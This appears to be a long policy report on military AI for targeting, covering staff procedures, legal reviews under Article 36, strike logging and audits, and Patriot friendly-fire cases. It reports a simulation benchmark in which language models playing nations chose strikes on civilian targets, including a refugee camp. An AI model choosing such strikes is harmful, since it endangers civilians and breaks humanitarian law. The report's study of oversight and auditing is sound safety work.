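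In one scenario, the United States sets up a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians, while staff also prepare plans for regime change in case the President orders it. A good brief has to state that the protection mission and these plans must stay separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that the mission is a pretext for invasion. A brief that omits this can still read well and contain no false statements. The models were weakest at identifying what the commander still needs to know before deciding, meeting 31 percent of the requirements in that area.

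Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human-written briefs for comparison, so these results don't show that the models are worse than a human staff. Another language model graded the briefs. Its grades matched those of four expert planners about as well as the planners' grades matched one another's, which was only moderately. The lead authors work for Scale AI, which sells its own planning software, Donovan. Pfaff says that Donovan, like most such systems, cannot calculate movement rates or account for terrain, and would produce a guess. Developers can connect a language model to a mapping program that does these calculations, so the commander should ask whether a figure came from the model or the mapping program.

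Missing data can also remove a good option. In an example from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, a target requires four missiles that only qualified aircrew may use. The software finds two suitable aircraft and two available pilots but has no record of the pilots' qualifications. If it includes the pilots in the plan, the squadron can point out a mistake, but if it leaves them out, the commander may never learn that the attack was possible.

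Lawyers need to see machine-drafted plans early. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three language models, and all three targeted civilian objects. The breach rates ranged from 16.7 to 66.7 percent. The models are old and the crises were simulated, so these rates don't predict what a current system would do in a headquarters. But the differences between them support Drinkall's point that choosing a model also means choosing a level of legal risk.

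Even a complete list of plans can be ranked using a judgment the commander doesn't see. Suppose the software scores each plan out of ten for speed and for civilian safety. Striking a warehouse gets 9 for speed and 4 for safety, while waiting to strike the trucks on an empty road gets 5 and 9. If speed counts for 60 percent of the total, the warehouse strike ranks first, by 7.0 to 6.6. Weighting the two equally puts the truck strike first, by 7.0 to 6.5. The commander is the one who must decide how much delay to accept for the sake of civilians, and so should see the weights and be able to change them.

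A staff can give the commander more options by writing at least one plan before seeing the software's, and by always including the option to wait. Software could produce hundreds of rejected plans, and most would waste the commander's time. The useful ones are those that failed because of a limit the commander can change, such as a schedule that keeps a ship in port until Thursday.

### Designing software for doubt

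Much of the published advice on these systems is about adopting them faster. In their July 2026 study, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco formally recommend making the data available, copying the development methods that worked for Maven and deploying the tools in real operations. Their advice on scrutiny comes in a discussion of risks, where they would limit language models to narrow jobs, such as preparing versions of a document for release to allies. They also call for well-designed interfaces, training and certification for operators, and continuous testing, with retraining for people and algorithms.

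The study doesn't specify what a well-designed interface should show, but it warns that leaders may cut staff and time too far once the software works, and that staff may stop checking because they believe the system "already cross-checks everything". It expects AI to shorten one stage of air planning, the allocation and scheduling of aircraft, from 12–18 hours to perhaps a few, with most of that time spent on people reviewing and revising the schedule. That division of time is sensible if headquarters protects the review hours when there is pressure to move faster.

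Pfaff's August 2026 monograph makes four recommendations that deal more directly with how people reason:

- evaluate how well a system's output supports human reasoning, as well as its accuracy, and make uncertainty visible on the screen;
- hold regular calibration reviews with operators, developers and the responsible institutions;
- identify in the design the decision points where a person must intervene, especially where uncertainty meets strategic concerns;
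- develop measures of how well the whole system, people included, fits its environment.

One of his proposed measures would work well as a staff procedure. When enemy armoured vehicles spread out in an unusual way, they may be staging a feint or protecting something valuable, or the pattern may mean nothing. Staff would write down all three explanations and score how far each one accounts for, ignores or contradicts the evidence. They would then have to record contrary evidence and consider the possibility that the pattern means nothing.

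Another measure, "cognitive resonance", is riskier. Pfaff borrows it from two researchers who define it as how closely a system's recommendations match the decision-maker's preferences and expectations. A display that matched the expectations of the *Vincennes* crew would have shown a diving fighter. A force that adopts this measure should also test how often the system changes a commander's mind when the commander is wrong. Pfaff acknowledges that his measures capture only part of the problem, and he does not report testing them.

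### Four procedures for ninety seconds

The Cove's essay includes draft procedures that an Australian unit could adopt before new doctrine arrives. It doesn't include how long each procedure takes, so the times below are rough estimates.

| Procedure | What people do | Likely time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken confidence and provenance | The operator states the recommendation, confidence score, model and data provenance; the commander acknowledges each by name | 20 seconds | A commander can repeat a number without understanding it |
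| Bias flag | A named person tags a recommendation if its data is of unknown origin, an ally supplied it, or the model has just changed | A few seconds, plus paperwork afterwards | The flag does not stop the strike |
| Second authority | Above a set level of risk, another officer must also approve | 30 seconds to several minutes | The unit sets the maximum delay and may set it too short |
| Legal officer's questions | The lawyer works through five questions, and the commander acknowledges them | At least 30 seconds | Six seconds for each question and its answer |

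The lawyer first checks, without relying on the AI, that the target is lawful. The next questions are whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate, where the data came from and which flags apply, and whether Australian rules of engagement permit the strike, whatever the ally's standard. The last is, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?" It may be the most useful of the five because it lets a lawyer raise a doubt without making a formal objection, but the script doesn't require the commander to take those ten seconds.

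The spoken exchange and the legal questions would take about 50 of the 90 seconds in the essay's scenario. The remaining time would allow for a second authority only if that officer was already listening and knew the target. The essay allows for a shorter spoken version when time is critical, with the four elements as a checklist for the commander to sign.

The bias flag takes the least time but could quickly lose its value. In a coalition that relies on an ally's software, almost every recommendation would carry the "partner-provided" tag, and people stop noticing a label that is always there. Separate tags for a model that changed this week and for data of unknown origin would be rarer and more informative.

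The Cove reports no tests of these procedures and presents them as examples for units to try before their next exercise. A trial could reuse the exercise test for approvers, with known errors mixed into the queue. Two similar teams would work through the same queue, only one using the procedures, and the organisers would compare how many errors each team caught, how many good targets it refused and how long it took.

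### The limits of machine explanations

A commander who doubts a recommendation may want the software to explain it. For an image, a program can highlight the pixels that most affected its answer. This could have revealed that the husky detector relied on snow. But if the highlighted area covers the truck, the officer still doesn't know whether a timber lorry would have produced the same result.

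A language model can give fluent reasons for a recommendation, but it generates them by predicting likely words, as it does all its text, so they may have little to do with how it reached the recommendation. The reasons can still point an officer to a document worth reading, but only the document counts as evidence.

Pfaff argues that commanders do not need full explanations of AI recommendations. They already use tools whose inner workings they don't understand, and trust them because staff calibrate the tools, procedures limit their use and colleagues check the results. He also cites Ulysses Grant, who won the Vicksburg campaign of 1863 after leaving his supply lines behind, against the accepted principles of the time. A rule requiring a conventional justification for every plan might have ruled out Grant's. This argument is reasonable for manoeuvre, where a commander mostly risks his own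 force. It is much weaker for attacking a building where civilians may be working, because the law requires an attacker to verify the target however clever the plan is.

Staff can often learn more by changing the inputs than by asking for reasons. They could remove the informant's eight-month-old report and run the ranking again. If the warehouse falls from 14th place to 200th, the commander knows that the recommendation depends on one old source, without having to know how the model works. The test can miss a problem if the same informant also supplied three other reports. With a language model, staff would need to run the test several times, since its answers can vary even with the same inputs.

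War on the Rocks warns that questioning the machine can use up the time it saved. A force can do most of the questioning before an operation, on fixed targets and the model's general behaviour, and leave only the newest facts to check in the final minutes.

### Dissent without a veto

As the airliner approached, an officer on the *Vincennes* called out that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning, but no procedure required anyone to resolve the doubt, and the attack went ahead.

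Staff could record an objection in a short written entry that the commander must answer, without each of them having a veto. The entry would include who objected, the specific fact behind the objection, what would settle it and what the commander decided. For the warehouse, an analyst might write that last month's image shows a flour company's sign and that a drone could check the building in ten minutes. The commander would then order the flight or write down why the strike can't wait. The entry has to stay with the target's record, since the 2019 note about Minab did no good in a separate system.

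Staff should attach most objections to the target file without delaying the strike. Suppose a headquarters handles 300 targets a day and each objection triggers a ten-minute check. If staff object to 5 percent of the targets, the checks take two and a half hours. If they object to 40 percent, the checks take 20 hours, and commanders will soon find ways to discourage objections. Automatic pauses are better reserved for a few kinds of evidence, such as signs of a school or hospital, or the loss of positive identification. When the enemy is already firing, the commander may have to answer objections aloud and record the answers afterwards.

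A written objection also shows investigators what the commander knew, so commanders may prefer that staff stay silent, and staff may object to everything to protect themselves. Requiring each objection to cite a specific fact would discourage purely defensive ones. For high-risk targets, the force could also require a named person to write "no objection" when there is none, so that nobody can avoid responsibility by leaving the field blank.

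Pfaff describes a wider version of this dilemma. If commanders are held responsible for everything they should have known, they may avoid systems they can't fully understand. If they are held responsible only for what they could have known, the machine's opacity can become an excuse for human failure. Recorded dissent eases the dilemma when a colleague has put a doubt in writing, because an inquiry can then ask what the commander did about it, but it doesn't help with faults that nobody noticed.

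## How can algorithmic decisions be audited against humanitarian law?

In an audit, someone who took no part in a decision compares its records with the rules, which can reveal faults that nobody noticed at the time. No treaty requires this for every strike, but armed forces already do much of the work. Lawyers review weapons before they enter service, software and staff keep records during operations, and investigators examine some strikes afterwards. An auditor can connect these stages only if each one leaves a record that people at the next stage can check.

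### The legal review before use

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but a 2019 count cited in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) found fewer than 20 known to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel has not joined either, and accounts of its practice conflict. Buchan lists it among the states that conduct reviews, while an article in the legal journal JUSTICE says it has no such procedures.

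A reviewer can approve a weapon with conditions that an auditor can later check. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist. If the vehicle later kills a farmer in a rainstorm, an auditor can compare its log with the checklist instead of debating whether the vehicle was good enough in general.

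Reviewers need test results to set those conditions, and rare errors are expensive to test for. If a detector makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. To show that it mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 1,000 for a military truck, testers must run it on about 3,000 varied images of ambulances without a single error. The result holds only for conditions like those in the images, so testing for snow would require another 3,000. In 2015, *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews*, a paper from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, recommended that states share information to reduce such costs.

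Passing the tests may not be enough if nobody can explain the results. Buchan warns that compliance without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". An enemy can also deceive a detector that passed its tests, for example by altering a school bus so that the detector classifies it as a military vehicle. Buchan suggests limiting the system to defence, predictable settings or direct human control if the experts can't satisfy the reviewers.

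### Does targeting software need a review?

Article 36 covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Lawyers usually define a means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. Buchan applies that definition and concludes that Lavender and Gospel need review, even though people make the final decision, but that navigation software does not. Klaudia Klonowska, in *Article 36*, finds the law unclear because the treaty does not define its terms.

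The United States conducts legal reviews only of "weapons or weapons systems". A 1979 Army regulation that Buchan quotes limits a weapon system to the components that directly injure or damage, a definition that would exclude Maven. Articles of War's *Fighting at Machine Speed*, a legal analysis of how the Army uses AI against enemy artillery, assumes that Maven's development was lawful without assessing it, so it is not evidence that Maven was reviewed.

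Reviewing every program that a headquarters uses would overwhelm its lawyers. In *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (Articles of War, 2025), Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja propose a "functional approach". Lawyers would ask what a system does and whether international law regulates those functions, without first settling whether the system counts as a means of warfare. They would examine how Maven detects and ranks targets, but could skip a tool that schedules fuel deliveries. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) argues for a broader review of all "technologies of warfare". The functional approach is easier to carry out, but someone still has to decide which functions are harmless, and even a map layer showing schools can become dangerous if it is out of date.

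### When does an update need a new review?

Buchan thinks a system needs another review only after a material change. Software that defends a state's own networks needs one if developers modify it to attack an enemy's, but making a drone lighter doesn't require one. The UK government (2016) re-reviews a system after "any change" in its use or capability, according to the passage Buchan quotes. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, which Buchan considers more than the treaty requires. The Strategist's *Modernising defence must respect international humanitarian law* warns that a weapon that keeps learning after approval could make its review redundant.

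Buchan's test works well when the change is visible, such as when a defensive program starts attacking. A new version of a model is harder to judge. Suppose an update cuts a detector's overall error rate from 6% to 4%, but on images of towns, which make up a tenth of the test set, the rate rises from 5% to 12%. The detector still has the same purpose and runs on the same drone, so nobody can tell that the change is material without separating the results by setting.

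The first legal review could specify what would trigger the next one. Developers would run each update through the same set of test images, kept out of training. Lawyers would review the system again if errors in any setting exceeded a stated limit, or if it was to be used against a new type of target or in a new theatre. With software that changes every 90 days, most updates would then take the lawyers little time. The test images would need regular replacement, because developers tend to tune a system to any test they know.

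### What a simulated war can show

Reviewers can also test how a language model chooses targets. In each run of Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones* benchmark, a single model plays six fictional nations for 14 turns after one of them, Oceana, launches a surprise air and missile attack on its neighbour. Each nation may choose up to three actions a turn from a list of 30, including peace talks, sanctions, patrols, and strikes on five military, five dual-use and five civilian targets. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, setting the crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East for ten runs each.

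Two of the four measures count strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. The other two assign each kind of target a fixed casualty figure, averaged from three of the deadliest recent attacks on that kind of target. One averages these figures across a model's civilian and dual-use strikes, and the other takes the highest figure in each run.

| Model | Runs with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per run | Dual-use strikes per run | Late turns with a civilian strike |
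|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 66.7 percent | 3.47 | 17.43 | 47.3 percent |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 16.0 percent |
| Gemini-2.5 | 16.7 percent | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.7 percent |

Civilian strikes became more common as the crisis went on. Across all three models, 2.5 percent of the first four turns included one, compared with 25.3 percent of the last five. Mean expected casualties per dual-use or civilian strike rose from 16.5 to 27.7. The region made little difference to civilian strikes. The models did not differ significantly in how often they hit dual-use targets, and the only statistically significant difference in civilian strikes per run was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5.

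Six nations with three actions a turn can take up to 252 actions in a run, so even LLaMA-3.1 used less than 2 percent of its possible actions on civilian targets. Half the options were strikes, which Drinkall says may have encouraged aggression. The prompts Drinkall prints tell the models to treat their decisions as if human lives depended on them, but never mention humanitarian law. The paper's lists of civilian sites are also inconsistent, with a commercial airport in one and a school in its place in another. All three models are now out of date, since OpenAI has released GPT-6, Google has released Gemini 4 and Meta has released its Muse models.

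A simulation can't show that a model broke the law, because nobody attacked anything. A strike on a dual-use target isn't necessarily unlawful either. A railway station can be a military objective if troops use it, and the game doesn't include the facts needed to judge proportionality. The civilian strikes are easier to judge. The list describes hitting a refugee camp as "causing extensive civilian harm" and mentions no military use, so a planner that picks it has failed a basic test.

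A reviewer could reasonably refuse to field a model that fails in this way, or limit it to other work. A pass would prove much less. Gemini-2.5 failed in 5 of 30 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 to 34 percent, and a real headquarters would use different prompts, data and safeguards. Drinkall also had no human players for comparison. The method is more useful than the scores because a force could rerun it with its own instructions whenever the model changes.

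### Ten days for a legal review

Careful review takes time, but on 28 September 2026 Pentagon chief Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the fielding of weapons that stop drones. Under the memo, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, lawyers should complete their reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. Systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation.

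Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's General Counsel through the counter-drone task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel, as in the first version. The corrected copy also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review". Vincent mentions no change to the ten-day limit.

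Ten days is probably enough to review a jammer or a net that catches small drones. These devices mostly act against objects, and a base under attack has good reason to hurry. Over a town, however, even a weapon aimed at drones can drop debris on people or hit the wrong aircraft. The ten days start only when the required information arrives, so the limit need not shorten the testing. Whether ten days is enough also depends on what information counts as "required". A reviewer who receives full test results can do a serious job in that time, but one who receives a sales brochure can only approve the device or ask for more information.

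The rule on explanations is a problem because, according to ExecutiveGov, it applies only to refusals, and the extra work discourages people from refusing, as it does in a targeting cell. The exemption for passive sensors also leaves a gap if a sensor's software supplies a gun with targets. Buchan notes that the Netherlands and Switzerland count a targeting sensor as part of the missile system it serves. The memo covers only counter-drone equipment, and its ten-day limit would be much harder to defend for software that selects buildings or people as targets.

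### What the log should hold

Once a system is in use, an auditor depends on its log. Filler distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the result. He expects AI to improve traceability, because software can keep a fuller and more objective record of the options it rejected than people under stress can.

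For each recommended strike, the log should save the software version and settings, the input data, what appeared on the screen and when, which files people opened, and what they decided. The input data is the easiest part to lose. If an analyst replaces an old image with a new one, an investigator six months later may see a school where the commander saw an empty yard. Saving a copy of the data is inexpensive, since a headquarters that handles 1,000 recommendations a day, each with 200 megabytes of images, would need 200 gigabytes of storage a day.

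Autonomous weapons are harder to log. Blycha and colleagues point out that they may act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene. Unlike a drone that flies home, one that dives into its target destroys its log in the explosion. It could send a small record just before impact, with a picture of the target, the score, the position and the rules it applied. Jamming would sometimes block the message, so a reviewer might allow such drones near civilians only when a second aircraft is recording. A copy of each log should also go to an office outside the unit, so that nobody can quietly edit it after a bad strike.

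### After the strike

After an attack, staff may have to carry out three different kinds of review. A strike assessment covers whether the weapon hit its target and what damage it did. A civilian-harm assessment covers whether civilians were hurt, how many and why. A formal investigation covers who did what and whether anyone broke a rule.

A force can answer the first question well without ever addressing the others. In the flour warehouse example, staff who see a collapsed roof in images could record "rocket store destroyed". If developers then use that record as training data, training will reinforce the program's mistake. Burning rockets usually explode, so a fire with no further explosions is a reason to doubt the label. Like an approver, the assessor should record a judgment before seeing the planners' label. Overhead images rarely show who was inside a building, so a civilian-harm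 team also needs hospital records, witnesses and local reports.

### Turning the law into questions

The question "Was the strike proportionate?" is too broad for an auditor to answer from a file, so the table breaks the three principles into narrower questions. The holders vary from force to force.

| Principle | Question for the auditor | Record needed | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Did the evidence available at the time show a military objective? | Target folder with dated sources; saved images | Intelligence staff |
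| Distinction | Did the system operate within its tested conditions? | Legal review, test report, mission log | Legal office, supplier, operating unit |
| Proportionality | Did anyone estimate the civilian harm for the actual time and weapon? | Damage estimate with its assumptions | Targeting staff |
| Proportionality | What military advantage did the commander expect, and why was the harm not excessive? | Commander's written reasons; legal advice | Commander's staff |
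| Precautions | Which further checks were available, and how long would they have taken? | Sensor and aircraft schedules | Operations staff |
| Precautions | Could someone have stopped the attack when new facts appeared? | Radio and message logs; drone link status | Operations centre and crew |

### A drone patrol and a garage

Suppose one of Colonel Marsh's drones destroys a moving vehicle inside her marked box at 03:12. The next day, villagers report that the vehicle was a timber lorry and that its driver died. The drone has returned with its log.

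On distinction, the log records that the detector labelled the lorry as the permitted model of rocket truck, and that there was fog from 02:50. The legal review had approved the detector for clear weather only, but the colonel's order doesn't mention fog. The officer who drafted it had seen the one-page approval, while the weather condition was in an annex. The order did forbid attacks when the view was unclear, but the drone tested only whether the picture was sharp, and the fogged image passed.

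The colonel had settled proportionality in advance by banning attacks when anyone was near the target, assuming that the people in a rocket truck would be soldiers. That judgment failed only because the lorry was misidentified, so it is not a separate error. As for precautions, the schedule shows that another drone with a different sensor was four minutes away, and the lorry would have stayed in the box for nine minutes, so a second look was feasible and had little downside.

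The auditor can now explain the strike without knowing how the detector works. The drone followed the order as its software interpreted it, but the order omitted a condition of the legal review. The drafting officer, whoever designed the approval form, and the colonel who signed all need to explain the omission.

In the second strike, software identifies a garage as an army repair workshop and recommends it as a target. At 14:20, a commander approves a strike for 14:30, but the aircraft is late. The bomb falls at 16:05, when people are queuing at the bakery next door, and kills eleven civilians.

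The software correctly identified the garage as a military objective. Two recent images show army lorries in the yard, the log shows that an analyst opened both, and the wreckage contains more lorries. The damage estimate was the problem. It predicted no more than two civilian deaths because the bakery closes in the early afternoon, and nobody reran it when the strike was delayed until 16:05. The message log shows that operations staff never told the estimators about the delay. There was time to rerun the estimate, since the garage would still have been there at midnight.

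The auditor can report a probable failure of precautions and recommend that the software cancel an estimate when the strike time changes. An audit of the AI alone would have found nothing wrong. The auditor can't determine from the records whether eleven deaths would have been excessive if the commander had expected them.

### What resists an audit

Two honest auditors could disagree about those eleven deaths because no agreed scale converts lives into military advantage. They can check that the commander had a sound estimate, gave reasons and decided consistently, although consistency doesn't make the decisions lawful. A commander who refused to strike a similar garage last week over an estimate of two deaths should be able to explain accepting an estimate of five today.

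Scoring compliance numerically doesn't remove disagreement about it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) applies a numerical compliance test to an invented defensive cyber system. The system scores about 0.91 for human control and passes except against wholly civilian targets, but three independent raters all scored it below the threshold. The paper calls the passing result its weakest claim. An audit form that rated a strike's proportionality 8 out of 10 would have the same problem, and a reader might mistake the rating for a measurement.

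Auditors may also be unable to reproduce what the software did. A language model's answers to the same request vary, and the supplier may have withdrawn the version in question. The behaviour of a network of agents can also depend on the messages they exchanged. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that interactions within such systems can produce behaviour that nobody programmed or can readily explain. An auditor who has the saved inputs and the old version can at least run the request many times. If the garage comes up in 48 of 50 runs, the original recommendation was typical of the software. If it comes up in only 20, the commander received as firm advice something the software would usually not have recommended.

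Auditors cannot get some of the records that exist. Armed forces usually keep their Article 36 reviews secret, and they may withhold logs that could reveal what a sensor can detect. Suppliers often hold the performance data, and Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can keep them from sharing it. Armed forces should secure access before they buy a system, through a contract that requires the supplier to keep old versions and let cleared auditors rerun them.

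Even a complete record can document a bad decision. An officer may read every warning, write down a reason and still approve a strike that no reasonable commander would have approved. Staff also learn what auditors look for. If 300 files contain the same sentence saying that the advantage outweighs the harm, staff are writing it out of habit, and the auditor should interview them.

### Near misses and refused targets

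An audit limited to strikes that killed civilians can mislead. Suppose 20 of 25 such strikes relied on target files more than a year old. If 80 percent of all strikes relied on files that old, the harmful strikes were no more likely than the others to use them, so the figure does not suggest that old files contributed to the harm. Auditors need a sample of the other strikes to make this comparison.

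Auditors should also look at near misses, such as an attack that a crew called off when a bus appeared. The bus may have exposed the same outdated estimate as the strike on the garage, but without the deaths. Rejected targets show what the software gets wrong before people correct it. If analysts reject a third of its recommendations in towns but a twentieth in open country, the developers know to examine how it selects targets in towns. Some rejections will also have been mistakes, which an audit of strikes alone would miss.

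Suppose a headquarters approves 600 targets in a month and refuses 400. Auditors could randomly pick 60 of the approved targets and 40 of the refused ones. If 6 of the 60 approved files have a serious fault, the rate among all approved targets is probably between 5 and 20 percent, which is precise enough to show whether there is a problem. A random sample this size can easily miss rare faults. If one file in 500 lists a school as a barracks, a sample of 60 has only about an 11 percent chance of including such a file. Auditors should therefore add every near miss and a larger share of the riskiest files, such as old ones and those for buildings near homes. The units being audited should not choose the files.

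### Using AI to check AI

Having software read the files is tempting because people can't read them all. The Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War* (2026) summarises Megan Ezekannagha's argument that AI can strengthen compliance with the law by improving target validation and reducing uncertainty. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* says that such claims in general "sit uneasily" with reports from Gaza. Both could be right, depending on how a force uses the time AI saves.

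The case for AI is strongest when the check has a definite answer. Software can check the no-strike list, reject an estimate made for the wrong hour, or flag a drone flying in fog it isn't approved for. Most of these checks need only ordinary programming, and a person can verify the results in seconds. The case is weaker for a program that scores proportionality, because nobody could test its scores against a right answer.

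Some programs fall between these extremes and look for signs of civilian life, as the updated Maven reportedly does. Like a second approver, they add little unless they have different evidence. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and a second program catches 90 percent of errors when it has independent evidence. If it has independent evidence on all 20, about two get through. If 12 of the errors come from a database that both programs use, the second program misses those and catches about 7 of the other 8, so about 13 get through, and the commander sees two programs in agreement on each one.

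If the checker also flags 5 percent of the 980 sound targets, it raises 49 false alarms alongside those 7 real ones, and tired officers may start to dismiss every alarm. The checker therefore needs different sources, such as school registers or recent commercial images, and preferably a different supplier. It should look for reasons not to strike, without seeing the first program's label. The exercise test for approvers would also work for the checker, with the known errors planted in the shared database.

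## How do commanders stay competent when the AI is unavailable?

A headquarters can lose its targeting software and the program that checks it at the same time. An enemy can jam the link to the sensors, break into the servers or cut a cable. Corrupted data can make the output wrong while the software runs normally. A supplier can withdraw its product, or a government can shut the supplier out. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic showed that this risk is real. The commander still has to decide what to attack, and the legal duties to verify targets and limit civilian harm still apply.

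A complete outage is obvious, so staff know to switch to whatever fallback they have practised. A partial failure is harder to handle because nobody knows when to switch. Suppose a headquarters is watching a valley for rocket trucks, and the feed covering the northern half freezes. The software keeps ranking trucks in the south, the map keeps updating, and the north looks empty. A damaged no-strike list would be worse, since it could lead staff to attack a hospital, not just miss a truck.

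Officers also need to be able to work without AI when the AI is available. Pfaff describes how AI moves people from assembling the picture of the battlefield to interpreting it. An officer who has never assembled one may not know where errors get in. For example, the date on a database entry can show when someone last edited the text rather than when anyone last looked at the building. That officer can sign for a target and take the blame for it, but can check the software's answer only against its earlier answers.

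This argument has limits, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. An analyst who can't search 10,000 images in a night can still tell whether one of them shows a rocket truck. Approvers need enough skill to judge a single case on their own, but they don't have to match the software's speed.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews had to judge a machine's answer in about a minute.

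The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Early on 23 March, a Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its flight profile and because it did not answer an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). The radar display showed the missile coming straight at the battery. The classification rules were much broader than the Iraqi threat required, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The battery's crew followed the rules of engagement and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

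The crew was expected to notice that the "missile" was an aircraft, but lacked much of the information and training needed to do so. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. Its crew had trained on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms, and had learned to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

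The Tornado's crew also had a failure they didn't notice. Ground staff had tested the IFF before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The inquiry concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. There was a procedure for flying home without IFF, but the crew didn't know they needed it.

After that shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire, and the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck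 a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged. The order shows how a human check can fail when the person making it has lost track of the machine's mode. The officer had authority, but he either did not know or had forgotten what his order would make the system do.

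### What Hawley recommended

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and warned about its automatic mode in 1992. After the war, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through a day of boredom followed by "one minute of panic".

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the Patriot shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew, with little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information had not reached the training courses. Crews qualified by performing set routines. The Army's board criticised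 these as "rote drills" and said that Patriot was too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

In October 2004, Hawley's team recommended that the Army redesign the operators' role so that soldiers really made the firing decisions, and that it develop more expert crews. A month later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". By 2017 Hawley had expanded these ideas, arguing that crews should learn from experience when to trust the system, that instructors should give them "tough cases", and that developers should be able to change the design after watching people use it.

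The Army adopted part of this. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported that courses had not become much longer, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they were truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

Hawley had predicted trouble, so he had some reason to see the shootdowns as proof. But the British inquiry separately criticised the crew's training and its trust in the system. It also listed seven other contributing factors, including the classification rules, the rules of engagement and the Tornado's route. American units fired 11 times in the war, hitting nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. The error rate was 18 percent, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could plausibly have been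 between 2 and 52 percent.

Even good training may not be enough. Hawley doubts that people can reliably watch a complex automatic system for long periods and step in at the right moment. He warns that simulators rarely reproduce the extreme situations in which a person is needed. If he is right, a force also has to restrict when it uses the automatic mode.

### Do people lose skills they once had?

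The Patriot crews had mostly never acquired the skills they needed. The best recent evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have comes from medicine.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced software in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. The software was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors performed the examinations.

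Before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards they found adenomas in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

But this was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Busier doctors or different patients could explain some of the fall in detection rates. The rates fell furthest at the clinics where they had been highest, which may partly be a return to normal after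 an unusually good few months.

Another reason for caution is that doctors using the software in the second period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first. The adjusted difference was not statistically significant, but such software usually raises detection, so something may have lowered the rate for everyone. The cause could have been a general loss of skill or attention, or a change in the patients or workload. Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose their skill at finding polyps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused.

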